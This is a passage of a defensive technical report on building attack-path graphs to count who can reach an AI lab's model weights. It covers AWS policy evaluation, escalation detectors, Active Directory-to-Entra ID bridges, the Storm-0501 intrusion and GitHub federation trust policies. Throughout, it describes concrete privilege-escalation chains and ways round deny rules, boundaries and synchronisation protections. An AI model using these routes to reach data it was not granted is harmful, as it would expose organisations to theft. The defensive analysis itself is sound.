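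AWS's policy simulator tests one action by one principal in one account at a time, so it can confirm a single edge but cannot find a chain of them. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud and Google's Security Command Center draw attack paths, but they emphasize paths that start from a machine exposed to the internet. An insider starts with a working account, so a lab also needs to search for paths that start from its own staff's accounts.

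### How many paths the detectors miss

Hu and colleagues turned their 219 templates into a detector, also called TAC, and compared it with PMapper and with Pacu and Cloudsplaining, which look for known patterns. They ran the comparison on 500 synthetic AWS configurations, a public set of 31 small ones, and two real configurations from a cloud security company.

| Detector | Missed, synthetic | Missed, public | Missed, real |
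|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0 of 2 |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 2 of 2 |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 2 of 2 |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 2 of 2 |

Both real cases involved chains of at least five steps, and the older tools could not follow chains that long across several categories, but two cases are too few for a reliable rate. A language model wrote the synthetic cases, and although the researchers checked each one by hand, the mix of cases affects the scores. The researchers say PMapper entirely misses three categories, which contain 198 of the 219 templates. It still missed only 12% of the synthetic cases, which suggests that most of them relied on the other two categories. Every case contained a real escalation, so the tests did not measure how often a detector raises a false alarm on a safe configuration.

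TAC took less than 40 seconds on the larger real configuration, which had 251 entities. SpecterOps ran AWSHound on a far larger organisation, with 160,000 nodes. Hu and colleagues leave very large deployments to future work.

They also built a version for outside auditors who are not allowed to see the whole configuration. It queries the customer about whether particular entities hold particular permissions, and the customer can decline to answer. With a limit of 100 queries, it missed 27% of the synthetic cases, about as many as Cloudsplaining missed with full access. An AI lab might prefer this arrangement, since a complete map of paths to its weights would be valuable to a thief.

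CloudLens instead records each permission as a short statement of which identity can do what to which other identity or data store. A second kind of statement records how an identity could change those permissions. A planning program, of the kind used to plan robots' actions, then looks for a series of steps that ends in an attack. This lets CloudLens search for ways to steal or destroy data as well as routes to administrator rights.

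Kazdagli and colleagues ran it on 14 real AWS configurations with 8,231 users. They found 507 users without administrator rights whose accounts an attacker could use for at least one of six kinds of attack. Most of the attacks took only two or three steps. The count of 507 includes attacks that delete or encrypt data, which were possible in almost every configuration, so it does not measure how many users could steal data. In the configuration where many users could steal data, the sensitive data was synthetic and deliberately open to most users.

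The planner ran out of memory on the larger configurations, so Kazdagli and colleagues split them by account and sometimes into smaller groups of users. Splitting by account can hide paths that cross from one account to another. On the same public set of 31 cases, CloudLens found 19. The other 12 involved services left out to keep the problem small, including SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and running machine-learning models.

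## Checking deny rules, conditions and permission boundaries

An edge drawn from an "allow" statement is false if another policy blocks the request. A graph builder that reads only the callers' policies can also miss a real edge, because a bucket's policy may admit a caller whose own policies never mention the bucket. *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning*, a paper from Amazon, criticises third-party tools for both errors, which they make because they match patterns in the text of policies. To avoid these errors, a graph builder has to combine the policies the way the cloud service does.

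### How AWS reaches a decision

AWS refuses every request by default, except those from an account's root user, the original login with full access. For all other callers, AWS (2025) describes the following order:

1. Explicit deny: AWS collects every policy that applies to the request and refuses it if any of them contains a matching deny statement.
2. Resource control policies: these organisation-level policies limit what anyone can do to an account's resources, and they must allow the request.
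3. Service control policies: these organisation-level policies limit what an account's principals can do, and they must also allow it.
4. Resource policies: if the caller and the resource are in the same account, an allow in the resource's own policy, such as a bucket policy, can settle the matter.
5. Identity policies: otherwise, a policy on the caller's user, group or role must allow the request.
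6. Permission boundary: if the caller has one, it must allow the request.
7. Session policy: someone who takes on a role starts a session, which can have a policy of its own. If it does, that policy must allow the request.

The two organisation-level policies protect against different callers. A service control policy on the account that holds the weights does not restrict a contractor whose account belongs to another organisation, but a resource control policy can. AWS gives every account a resource control policy that allows everything, and nobody can detach it, so resource control policies restrict access only through their deny statements.

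The steps become a formula if each policy stands for the set of requests it allows. A request here includes the caller, the action, the resource and circumstances such as the network it comes from. When the caller and the resource share an account:

Allowed = (RCP ∩ SCP ∩ (Direct ∪ ((Identity ∪ Role) ∩ Boundary ∩ Session))) − Deny

RCP and SCP are the resource control policies and service control policies. Direct contains the requests that a resource policy grants to a particular user or session, and Role contains those it grants to a role. Deny contains every request that matches any deny statement. If a caller has no permission boundary or no session policy, the set for the missing one contains all requests.

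A permissions boundary does not always cap what a principal can do, because a resource's own policy can grant a user access directly. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* (IAM is its identity and access management system) gives the example of a user, Nikhil, whose boundary does not mention the service that stores secrets. If the policy on a secret grants Nikhil access by name, he can still read it. His boundary also explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs, and no bucket policy can override that. A boundary therefore protects the weight bucket better if it explicitly denies access than if it merely omits the bucket.

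A role's permission boundary still applies when a bucket policy names the role as the principal, but not when the policy names everyone and uses a condition to narrow the grant to that role.

When the caller and the resource are in different accounts, both sides must agree:

Allowed = (RCP ∩ SCP ∩ Resource ∩ Identity ∩ Boundary ∩ Session) − Deny

*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates cross-account access with a role called Ace in one account and a bucket called Photo in another. Ace can read the bucket only if both Ace's identity policy and the bucket policy allow it. The bucket policy can allow access by admitting Ace's whole account, so a graph builder that searches the policy for Ace's name would miss this edge.

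Paths to the weights can depend on role trust policies and encryption key policies, which must explicitly allow access even within one account, so an identity policy is never enough by itself. AWS deny statements can also be written to block everyone except the principals they list. Such a statement still blocks a listed principal that has a permission boundary, so a graph that treats that principal as exempt contains a false edge.

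### Google Cloud, Azure and Entra ID

The AWS formula does not carry over to the other clouds. On Google Cloud, a role that someone grants on an organisation, folder or project also applies to the buckets inside it. A deny policy overrides such grants, but it can exempt named principals and can block only the permissions that Google supports for this purpose. A principal access boundary lists the resources that a set of principals is eligible to use. It grants nothing, like a boundary on AWS, but for the permissions it covers, no grant on the bucket can get around it:

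Allowed = (Allow ∩ Eligible) − Deny

Some buckets still use Google's older access lists for individual files. These can let in a reader who has no role on the bucket, so they need a separate check.

On Azure, a role condition narrows one grant, for example to files with a particular tag. Azure combines grants, so a second grant without the condition restores full access. Deny assignments override grants, but Azure mostly creates them to protect resources it manages, so a lab cannot rely on them as a general tool. Neither control applies to requests made with the storage account's access keys. Unless the lab has disabled those keys, anyone who can list them can read the weights without holding a role on the data.

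Entra Conditional Access checks conditions such as the user's location and device when Entra ID issues a token, the temporary pass that the user then presents to Azure. A thief who copies the token may be able to use it from somewhere else until it expires, typically after about an hour, unless the service rechecks the conditions. A graph should therefore attach these rules to the edge for signing in, not to the edge for reading the file. Conditional Access rules for users do not cover service identities.

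### One request, worked by hand

In a fictional lab, a role called Eval runs tests on finished models. Eval belongs to the same AWS account as the weight bucket, which uses Amazon's default keys, so permission to read is enough. Three policies matter:

- Eval's identity policy allows it to read every bucket in the account.
- Eval's permission boundary allows it to read the buckets for datasets and results, and omits the weight bucket.
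- The weight bucket's policy denies every request from outside the lab's private network. AWS's *Access Control Verification for Everyone* (2020) includes a sample policy with a deny of this kind.

Eval requests a checkpoint from inside the network. The deny rule does not match, the organisation-level policies allow the request, and the bucket policy grants nothing. The identity policy allows the request but the permission boundary does not, so AWS refuses it. If the request comes from outside the network, the deny rule matches and AWS refuses it at that step. An edge based on the identity policy alone would be wrong in both cases.

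Now a colleague adds an allow statement to the bucket policy. The result depends on whom the statement names and where the request comes from.

| Whom the new statement names | Inside the network | Outside the network |
|---|---|---|
| The role Eval | No, because of the boundary | No, because of the deny |
| One session of Eval | Yes | No, because of the deny |
| Everyone, with a condition that the caller's role is Eval | Yes | No, because of the deny |

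Whoever assumes a role normally chooses the session name, so granting one session access to the bucket can give it to everyone who can assume the Eval role.

An attacker can also change location. Someone who steals Eval's credentials and uses them at home gets nothing, but the same credentials work from a training server inside the network. The edge in the last two rows therefore requires both Eval's credentials and a machine inside the network, and the defender can handle it like the other combinations of rights. An employee who works inside the network already meets the location condition.

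A condition on a tag can be even weaker. Suppose the lab removes the colleague's statement and adds the weight bucket to Eval's boundary, but only for files tagged "released". A new checkpoint is tagged "internal", so Eval can't read it. But if Eval's policies and boundary also let it edit tags in that bucket, Eval can change the checkpoint's tag to "released" and then read it. A graph builder should treat a tag condition as met for any principal that can edit the tag.

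### Testing every circumstance at once

The simplest way to check an edge is to simulate the request. According to AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*, the simulator evaluates identity policies and permission boundaries, though only one boundary at a time, and can show how resource policies affect users. Each run tests one combination of conditions, so if the answer depends on ten independent yes-or-no conditions, there are 1,024 combinations to test.

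A solver, a program that finds values to satisfy a logical formula or proves that none exist, can cover them all together. In 2018, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described Zelkova, which AWS built for this purpose. Zelkova turns each statement into a formula about the caller, the action, the resource and any conditions. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the allow statements and D₁, D₂ and so on are the deny statements, a policy becomes

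(A₁ OR A₂ OR …) AND NOT (D₁ OR D₂ OR …)

A defender can test the lab's network rule by adding the requirement that the request reads the weights from outside the network. If the solver proves that no request satisfies the combined formula, the policy doesn't allow any caller to read the weights from there.

This method catches mistakes that are hard to see when reading a policy. Backes and colleagues show two nearly identical policies for a message queue, both meant to accept messages from a single source. One uses a condition that also holds when a request has no source, so anyone can send a message.

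Wildcards in policies make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In practice, Zelkova answered 99% of a random sample of one million questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or the question involves something it cannot handle. A graph builder should record an "unknown" result as a possible edge.

Zelkova analyses policies one at a time, and Barnett and colleagues show that simply combining its results can give the wrong answer. In the Photo example, the bucket policy alone grants Ace no access because it names only Ace's account. Requiring both policies to allow Ace separately would therefore reject a request that AWS allows. Their model evaluates the bucket policy once for Ace and once for Ace's account, and allows the request if at least one of those evaluations allows it and Ace's identity policy does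 too.

The researchers, who all worked at AWS, compared this model with AWS's real authorisation code and with a program they wrote from AWS's public documentation. The model matched the code on all of the roughly 1,500 combinations of policies and requests tested, but the program missed two unusual cases, one involving the deny statement that ignores its own exemptions. AWS has since amended the documentation. Outside toolmakers cannot see the code and have to work from the documentation, so their edges may contain similar errors.

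Barnett and colleagues varied whether each policy allowed or denied a request, and relied on Zelkova for the wording inside the policy. The median time for a million random requests to the new model was 182 milliseconds. At that speed, checking 70,000 principals one after another against a single bucket would take about three and a half hours.

### What Access Analyzer reports

AWS's Access Analyzer analyses combined policies to report who can use a resource. In June 2025, AWS extended it to cover access from inside an organisation. The customer selects important resources, and each day the service lists the users and roles that can access them. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, its analysis covers resource and identity policies, both kinds of organisation-level policy and permission boundaries.

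The internal analysis covers storage buckets and some database resources. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* does not list encryption keys, shared file systems or disk snapshots for this analysis, although the service can check all three for access by outsiders. A lab that uses customer-managed keys has to find out separately who can decrypt the weights, and it needs another tool to check copies on a training cluster's shared file system. The internal analysis also does not work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. AWS charges for each resource it monitors, so keeping the weights in a few buckets costs less.

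Access Analyzer reports which roles already have access, not chains of edges. In the earlier help-desk example, it would list only role C. The lab can still use it to check the last edge of each path. If it lists a role that has no edge to the bucket in the lab's graph, the graph is probably missing one. If the graph has an edge to the bucket from a role that Access Analyzer does not list, that edge may be false.

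### When an attacker can remove the deny

A deny rule protects the weights only while it exists. Kazdagli and colleagues point out that tools such as Zelkova analyse an organisation's current state, so they do not show whether an attacker could change the rules first.

*Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) gives an example with an administrator role in one department and a classified bucket whose policy lets in only another department's roles. The administrator can manage roles in its own department, but a deny rule prevents it from changing itself. It can still create a new role, give that role control over storage and assume it. The new role cannot read the bucket at first, but it can delete the bucket's policy and then read it.

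Permission boundaries have a similar weakness. AWS describes an administrator whose boundary excludes storage but who can create users with access to it, and concludes that the company is in effect trusting him with storage.

Model checking, which explores the states a system can reach, can find such sequences. Shevrin and Margalit represent the configuration and the attacker's credentials as true-or-false variables, and each action as a rule that changes them. A solver checks whether one action reaches the target, then whether two actions do, and so on up to a limit. Unlike the fixed-point loop, this method handles attackers who lose some rights on the way to gaining others.

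They tested the method on data from a large financial institution. In single accounts with 200 to 700 resources, it found planted attacks of one to five steps in less than 40 seconds on a laptop. Finding a two-step attack across 80 accounts took six and a half minutes.

The institution's security team then asked 141 questions about who could reach particular data or message queues in configurations that were not yet in use. The method found at least one path for 99 of them. Single-step paths made up 60% of the results, and some of those were legitimate access. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing. In one case, someone had copied a deny statement from another account without changing the account number, so it blocked nobody. A graph builder that matched the role by name alone would have applied the deny and left out a real edge.

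The method found no path for the other 42 questions. Shevrin and Margalit concluded that the targets were unreachable, but the search stopped at ten steps, so it could not rule out longer paths.

The model ignores network restrictions and predates resource control policies, so it can report paths that those controls block. Its formula also lets any bucket policy in the same account bypass a permission boundary, even when the policy names a role and the boundary should apply. Hu and colleagues found that the model also entirely misses permission delegation, the largest of their five categories.

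### Keeping certain and possible edges apart

When Shevrin and Margalit's model cannot evaluate a statement's condition, it treats an allow statement as applying and a deny statement as not applying. This makes the graph less likely to miss an attack path, but it also mixes paths that work with paths that only might work.

A defender can separate certain edges from possible ones by evaluating each request twice, first under assumptions that favour the attacker, then assuming that doubtful allow statements fail and doubtful deny statements apply. If both evaluations allow the request, the edge is certain. If both deny it, there is no edge. If the results differ, the edge is possible.

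This test can mark an edge as possible when no request could ever use it. Suppose one policy allows a request only from inside the network and another denies it only from inside the network. Checked separately, each condition might or might not hold, so the test marks the edge as possible. But no location meets the allow condition and avoids the deny. A solver can prove that the edge does not exist because it uses the same unknown location in both conditions.

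The defender then runs the backward search from the weights twice, first with only the certain edges and then also including the possible ones. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the number of people who can reach the weights. In the help-desk example, the researcher's own path is certain. Because the researcher has a security key, the thirty help-desk workers' paths count as possible rather than certain. The lower bound is therefore 1 and the upper bound is 31.

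The upper bound can be too low if the graph leaves out a service, because neither count includes paths through that service. The lower bound can also be wrong if the exported configuration is out of date.

False edges make engineers waste time investigating paths that nobody can use, and they may lead a lab to remove permissions that people need. They can also make the wrong node look like a choke point, so the lab fixes that node while a real path stays open. A missing edge produces no warning, so the lab may learn of it only after a theft.

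Doubtful edges therefore belong in the graph. AWS made a similar choice for Access Analyzer's search for outside access. In the rare cases where the service cannot determine whether a policy lets an outsider in, it reports a finding. But if a lab never resolves its possible edges, its upper bound may include most of its staff. The lab should first resolve the edges that affect the count most. In the help-desk example, finding out whether the help desk can replace the researcher's security key would settle the matter for all thirty workers.

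## Joining on-premises Active Directory to cloud identity

A lab that searches its Active Directory graph and its cloud graph separately can miss a path to the weights, even if both results are correct. The Active Directory graph doesn't include the weights, because they are in the cloud, and the cloud graph doesn't show who can take over the office accounts behind the cloud ones. If a clerk can reset an engineer's office password, and the same password opens the engineer's cloud account, the path crosses an edge between the two accounts that is missing from both graphs.

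Until August 2024, BloodHound had no edges between its Active Directory and Entra ID graphs. *Hybrid Attack Paths, New Views* (Kohler, 2024) describes the first ones, which link an Active Directory account to its Entra ID counterpart in both directions. According to SpecterOps, some organisations that had shown no path to a domain administrator then turned out to have many. Some paths passed through the cloud into a different forest, a group of domains that is supposed to be a security boundary. SpecterOps does not say how many organisations were affected.

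### The bridges between the two systems

| Bridge | Direction | What carries it | Edge it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory synchronisation | Mainly office to cloud | Synchronisation server and its accounts | Server's administrators → synchronised accounts |
| Password hash synchronisation | Office to cloud | The same server | Office account → its cloud account |
| Pass-through authentication | Office to cloud | Agent on a company server | Office account → its cloud account; agent's administrators → everyone who signs in through it |
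| Federation | Office to cloud | Federation server and its token-signing key | Holder of the key → users the server vouches for |
| Seamless single sign-on | Office to cloud | A computer account in Active Directory | Holder of that account's key → synchronised users |
| Password write-back | Cloud to office | Synchronisation software | Cloud account → its office account |
| Device management | Either | Management server or cloud service | Its administrators → people signed in on managed machines |

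A synchronisation server copies users and groups from Active Directory into Entra ID. Microsoft's *Accounts for integrating with Active Directory* lists separate accounts for running the service, connecting to Active Directory and writing to Entra ID. Whoever administers the server can usually gain control of all three. The default installation gives the account that connects to Active Directory both replication rights needed to copy password data. Microsoft advises removing those rights if the company does not synchronise passwords.

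Synchronisation can also create a path from one office domain to another. SpecterOps' *Entra Connect Attacker Tradecraft* (2025) describes this path between two domains that share one tenant (a company's own Entra ID directory). An attacker who fully controls the first domain, but has only an unprivileged foothold in the second, can use synchronisation to add a credential to a privileged account in the second. The attack relies on default write permissions and fails for accounts that do not inherit permissions from the folder above them, so a graph builder has to check the inheritance setting for each account.

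Password hash synchronisation sends Entra ID a hash derived from each password, so a password reset in Active Directory soon works in the cloud. With pass-through authentication, Entra ID sends the password to an agent on a company server, and the agent checks it against Active Directory. An intruder who controls that server can capture passwords as they arrive or approve incorrect ones.

In a federation, the company's own server checks the user and issues a signed token, which the cloud accepts if the signature is valid. Anyone who holds the signing key can impersonate users without their passwords, as intruders did in 2023 with a stolen Microsoft key. SpecterOps found a similar weakness at a client that used the sign-in service OneLogin. Its testers started with an unprivileged Active Directory account, took over the domain and then reached the servers that connected it to OneLogin. Through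 the connector they obtained a signing key, which let them sign in as an administrator of 56 AWS accounts. To see a path like this, a lab needs exports from Active Directory, the sign-in service and AWS.

Seamless single sign-on lets employees on the office network use cloud services without typing a password. It depends on a computer account in Active Directory whose key Entra ID also holds, and anyone with that key can produce sign-in tickets for synchronised users. In an export, the account looks like an ordinary computer, so the graph builder has to look for it by name.

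Password write-back works in the opposite direction, copying a new cloud password to the on-premises account, so a help desk that can reset cloud passwords may have a path to a domain administrator. Microsoft is adding more ways to copy data from the cloud to Active Directory. Petri's *Microsoft Entra Adds Identity Governance, Cloud Sync, and Access Management Updates* reports an August 2026 feature that copies attributes back from Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Entra Diff (2026), which tracks Microsoft's documentation, lists new guidance on creating Active Directory entries from Entra ID. Copying a group can give someone control of an account, because whoever edits the cloud group may gain the rights of its on-premises counterpart, but copying an email address normally does not.

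Device management can create a path even between accounts that have no link. Another SpecterOps test targeted a cloud backup service whose accounts the client had deliberately kept out of Active Directory and protected with multifactor authentication. The testers gained control of SCCM, Microsoft's tool for managing Windows machines, and used it to run a program on a backup administrator's computer. They copied the administrator's browser session, which had already passed the multifactor check. In a third test, an AWS key left on a developer's Mac led through old cloud backups to Jamf, a tool for managing Macs, and from there to the company's other Macs.

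As of August 2025, SpecterOps had designed edges for SCCM and for Intune, Microsoft's cloud service for managing devices, but had not finished adding them to BloodHound. A lab whose tool lacks these edges can add them through OpenGraph.

### Matching one person's accounts

To draw these edges, a graph builder must match on-premises accounts to cloud accounts. Names and email addresses are poor evidence because people share names and addresses change. Entra ID matches accounts by a source anchor, an identifier that it stores with the cloud account and normally takes from the on-premises account. BloodHound uses a similar identifier. Kohler explains that BloodHound draws an edge when Entra ID marks a user as synchronised and records the identifier of the matching Active Directory account.

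Matching accounts by name can create false attack paths and hide real ones. Suppose a lab employs an administrator and a salesperson who are both called Wei Chen. If the graph links the salesperson's on-premises account to the administrator's cloud account, it shows a path to the weights for everyone who can reset the salesperson's password and no path for those who can reset the administrator's.

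If Entra ID matches an Active Directory account to the wrong cloud account, it gives someone access they should not have. The documentation for Maester, a tool that tests Microsoft cloud settings, warns that colleagues with the same name could gain access to each other's data. When a new account arrives from Active Directory, Entra ID first looks for a cloud account with the same source anchor (a hard match). If it finds none, it looks for one with the same sign-in name or main email address (a soft match). If either match succeeds, the Active Directory account takes over the cloud account and, with password hash synchronisation, replaces its password. Nahum, a researcher at the security company Semperis, showed that an attacker with certain privileges could abuse hard matching to take over a synchronised Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra ID. The right to create Active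 Directory accounts or edit their identifiers can therefore create an edge to the cloud.

Even a correct match between two accounts does not prove that control of one gives control of the other. According to SpecterOps' *SyncedToEntraUser*, the office password may work in the cloud if the company uses password hash synchronisation, pass-through authentication or seamless single sign-on. The reverse edge requires password write-back, according to SpecterOps' *SyncedToADUser*. The identifiers do not show these settings, so either edge is unconfirmed until the lab checks them. If sign-in also needs a security key, the edge requires both the password and the key. BloodHound stores matches between Okta accounts and accounts in other systems as non-traversable edges.

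The lab also needs matches to count people correctly. An administrator with an ordinary account and a separate privileged account is one person, even if neither account can control the other. The lab can link the two accounts through its staff records, but the path search should not follow that link.

### Storm-0501's route from office domains to the cloud

Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (August 2025) describes an attack on a large company with several subsidiaries. Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that steals data and demands ransoms. The subsidiaries had separate Active Directory domains and several Entra ID tenants, with synchronisation servers between them. Microsoft's detailed account begins after the intruders had become domain administrators.

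The last column of the table is a judgement based on that account, not the result of a test by Microsoft.

| What the intruders did | Right or setting they used | Would a joined graph show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Took over a synchronisation server and copied password data from the directory | Domain administrator and replication rights | Yes |
| Mapped the first tenant's users, roles and resources | Read access of the server's cloud account | No, because reading the configuration does not give control of another identity |
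| Moved to another domain and took over a second synchronisation server | Access across domains, which Microsoft does not specify | Only if the graph covers both domains and both tenants |
| Reset the office password of a synchronised Global Administrator | Control of the office account and password hash synchronisation | Yes |
| Registered their own second factor for that account | The account had no second factor | Only if the export includes registered sign-in methods |
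| Signed in to the Azure portal from a server joined to both systems | Control of a device that met the Conditional Access rule | Yes, if the graph can require both the account and the device |
| Made the tenant trust a sign-in domain they controlled | Global Administrator's right to add federated domains | The right, yes; the new domain, only after another export |
| Made the account an owner of every available Azure subscription | Global Administrator's right to elevate its own access, then the right to assign roles | Yes |
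| Opened storage to the internet, took its access keys and copied the data | Owner's rights over storage | Yes |

Before moving to the second tenant, the intruders tried to sign in as several privileged users in the first. They seem to have had valid passwords, but multifactor authentication and Conditional Access stopped them. A graph that ignored second factors would have given those users the same kind of edge as the unprotected Global Administrator. The real path would have appeared among several false ones, and a defender could easily have fixed the wrong account first.

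The intruders got in through a Global Administrator account that was set up for a program. They found it with AzureHound, which collects Azure data for BloodHound. A single export from the second domain and its tenant could have revealed the account's three weaknesses: it was synchronised, it had the highest role, and it had no second factor.

After copying the data, the attackers deleted as much of the original and its backups as they could and demanded a ransom. A graph whose only targets are readable copies of the weights would cover the theft but miss some of the rights that allow deletion.

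### Microsoft's restrictions on synchronisation

In August 2024, Microsoft cut the listed permissions of the synchronisation role in Entra ID from 48 to one, which is read-only. Tenable's *Despite Recent Security Hardening, Entra ID Synchronization Feature Remains Open for Abuse* describes a test of what the role still allowed. An account with only this role could still reset a synchronised user's password, because the role has unlisted rights. Tenable concluded that such an account could also create and edit users and manage synchronised groups. It could no longer change cloud-only accounts or add credentials to other applications.

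Entra ID does not label the role as privileged, and a graph builder that reads only the listed permissions would draw no edge from it. The builder therefore needs a special rule that links the role to every synchronised account. It needs the same rule for a second, undocumented role, in which Tenable found the same hidden rights, and for an application permission for synchronisation, which let Tenable's test program reset a password.

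Kha, an identity architect at Semperis, advises protecting the synchronisation account as strictly as the company's most powerful accounts and restricting it to trusted network addresses. Petri's *Stop Treating Entra Connect Like Middleware* reports that an application identity replaced this user account by default in July 2025, and warns that a standby synchronisation server needs the same protection as the main one. Microsoft told customers to upgrade the synchronisation software by 30 September 2026. In May 2026, it also announced that an authorised cloud administrator must sign in and approve changes to the synchronisation settings.

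Hard matching became stricter too. Microsoft first announced June 2026 as the start date for blocking hard matches to existing cloud accounts with Entra roles, but its documentation gives 1 July. The protections also cover accounts eligible for a privileged role and accounts that already have a recorded office identifier. itelio's *Security hardening to prevent user account takeover in Microsoft Entra Connect Sync* reproduces a notice that the rollout was planned to finish by late September. Cloud-managed accounts with write-back enabled are exempt, and administrators can temporarily switch off the protection for recorded identifiers.

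These measures make synchronisation harder to abuse, but they don't change its normal function. Storm-0501 changed a password in Active Directory, and the server copied it to the cloud as it would for any employee. The edge from an on-premises account to its cloud account therefore remains after every upgrade.

Microsoft is also moving customers to a newer product, Cloud Sync, in phases that began with notices in July 2026. A lab that makes the move should export its configuration again, because the same edges may then belong to different machines and identities.

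### Keeping administrators' accounts in the cloud

A lab removes that edge for its most powerful users by giving them separate accounts that exist only in the cloud, as Microsoft recommends for Global Administrators and other privileged groups. A password reset in Active Directory then does not affect the privileged account, and the synchronisation role cannot change that account. Since early 2026, Microsoft has also let organisations convert synchronised users to cloud-managed ones, so a lab does not always have to create new accounts.

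A separate account gives little protection if its owner uses it on an ordinary office computer. The client in the SCCM test had separated its backup accounts from Active Directory, but the testers got in through an administrator's workstation. Administrators therefore also need dedicated devices that the office management system does not control. Microsoft describes keeping administrative accounts, workstations and groups in an environment with stronger controls than the rest of the company. Whoever manages the dedicated devices has an edge in the graph to every administrator who uses them, so that group has to stay small.

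Entra ID's protections against account matching depend largely on whether an account has an Entra role. A person who can read the weights through an AWS role may have no Entra role, so Entra ID treats their account as ordinary. Someone who can create an on-premises account with the same sign-in name or email address might take over the cloud account through a soft match. Microsoft offers settings that block hard and soft matching, and advises customers to keep both on except when they need to match accounts.

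This separation mostly adds administrative work. Each administrator has a second account, a second computer and at least one more security key. Disabling a departing employee's office account no longer disables the privileged one, so the lab has to do that separately. Someone also has to replace lost keys without going through the ordinary help desk. This is manageable for a handful of administrators, but programs that need access to both systems are harder to separate.

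### What the help desk adds to the count

The six administrators in the fictional lab sign in to AWS through Entra ID and then assume the role Release. Their accounts come from Active Directory through password hash synchronisation, and each sign-in requires a password and a security key. The same six people run the domain, the synchronisation server and the device management system, so including those systems does not increase the count.

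The lab has five help-desk staff, none of them engineers. They can reset the administrators' passwords in Active Directory and enrol a new security key in Entra ID for an administrator who has lost one. Neither action needs a second person's approval.

The Active Directory graph shows that the help desk can reset six office passwords, but it contains no weights. The cloud graph shows that the help desk can replace six security keys, which is not enough to sign in without the passwords. In the joined graph, each help-desk worker can meet both requirements alone:

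(reset the password AND enrol a new key) → administrator's account → Release → weights

The edges are certain, unlike those in the earlier help-desk example, where the researcher's key might have blocked the path. There are 30 such edges, one for each pairing of a help-desk worker with an administrator, but they add only five people, raising the count from 6 to 11.

Removing either right would return it to 6. If the help desk lost the right to enrol keys, an administrator who lost a key at night would have to wake a colleague. The lab keeps the arrangement for now.

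## Adding build pipelines and workloads that sign in by federation

So far, the fictional lab's count includes only people with a route through an administrator's account. Programs can reach the weights too, including some that run outside the cloud and sign in from there. The most common of these is a build pipeline, which tests and deploys software automatically when someone changes the code. A cloud export shows that a role accepts sign-ins from a code-hosting service such as GitHub or GitLab, but not who controls the pipeline, because that information is in the service's own settings.

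### How a pipeline signs in without a key

On GitHub, a repository holds a project's code, and a branch is a separate line of changes to that code. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists the jobs to run and the events that start them, such as a push (an upload of changes to a branch). Each job runs on a machine called a runner. A job can name an environment, a deployment target such as "production", which may have its own rules about who must approve the job.

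A deployment job needs cloud credentials. The older method is to store a long-lived cloud key in GitHub's settings. Workload identity federation, which GitHub introduced in 2021, uses a signed token instead:

1. The job requests a token from GitHub, which the workflow must permit.
2. GitHub signs a token that describes the job, including its repository, branch and environment.
3. The job sends the token to the cloud and names the role it wants.
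4. The cloud checks the signature against GitHub's published keys and compares the token with the role's trust policy.
5. If they match, the cloud returns short-lived credentials for the role.

The comparison in step 4 covers three fields. The issuer is the service that signed the token, the audience is the recipient it is meant for, and the subject identifies the job. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* gives the example `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/demo-branch`, which identifies a job on one branch of one repository. The issuer is normally the same for every GitHub customer, and Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* notes that the audience for AWS is usually the same too. When both are the same, only the subject distinguishes the lab's jobs from a stranger's.

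Federation removes the need for a stored key, which anyone who copies it can use until someone revokes it. According to Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023), a GitHub token lasts less than five minutes and stops working when its job ends. However, TrustFix's *80% of GitHub Repos Still Use Static AWS Credentials in 2026* (2026) scanned 54,767 workflows that use AWS in public repositories and found stored keys in 80.7% of them. A lab should therefore search its pipelines for stored keys as well as read its trust policies.

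Federation doesn't reduce what the role can do, and it gives anyone who controls the repository control of the role, even if they have no cloud account.

### Deriving edges from a trust policy

A principal P has an edge to a role R if P can control a job whose token satisfies R's trust policy. To find these edges, a graph builder needs two exports, one from the cloud and one from the code-hosting service. BloodHound's GitHub extension can supply the second. The builder then works through each role that accepts an outside issuer:

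1. Read the conditions on the subject, and treat a missing condition as one that accepts everything.
2. Find every repository, branch and environment that meets the conditions.
3. Add a node for the jobs that qualify, with an edge from it to the role.
4. Draw an edge to that node from everyone who can control such a job.

The node should represent the jobs that a role accepts, not the whole repository. Suppose one role accepts any branch of a repository and a second role accepts only its main branch. If the repository were a single node, everyone who can push to any branch would appear to control both roles.

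| What the subject rule requires | Jobs the role accepts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Jobs from any repository on GitHub |
| An organisation name starting with "examplelab" | Jobs from any organisation with such a name, including one a stranger registers |
| The lab's organisation | Jobs from every repository the lab has |
| One repository | Jobs from any branch, tag, environment or pull request in it |
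| One repository and one branch | Jobs on that branch that name no environment |
| One repository and one environment | Jobs that name the environment, from any branch its settings allow |

For the first two rows, the builder should add a node for outsiders, so that the backward search reports a path from the public internet. A lab with GitHub's enterprise product can avoid an edge from that node by requiring an issuer address that only its own jobs use. Datadog Security Labs notes that this keeps outsiders out even if the subject condition is missing.

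*Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) describes how mapping each repository or job to its own role becomes hard to manage and audit as repositories and jobs multiply. A rule that accepts the whole organisation avoids that mapping, but it lets people on unrelated projects use the role.

Other services follow the same pattern with different fields. Wiz found more than twenty vendors that offer federation with AWS. For Microsoft Defender, a condition on the session name separates one customer from another, and some vendors use audience values that look unique to each customer but aren't. A builder therefore needs a separate rule for each issuer. Container clusters can also issue tokens, and the edge then starts from whoever can run a program under the accepted account.

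### Any branch compared with a protected environment

The table compares a rule that accepts any branch of one repository with one that accepts only a protected environment. A protected environment here accepts jobs only from the main branch and requires someone other than the job's author to approve them.

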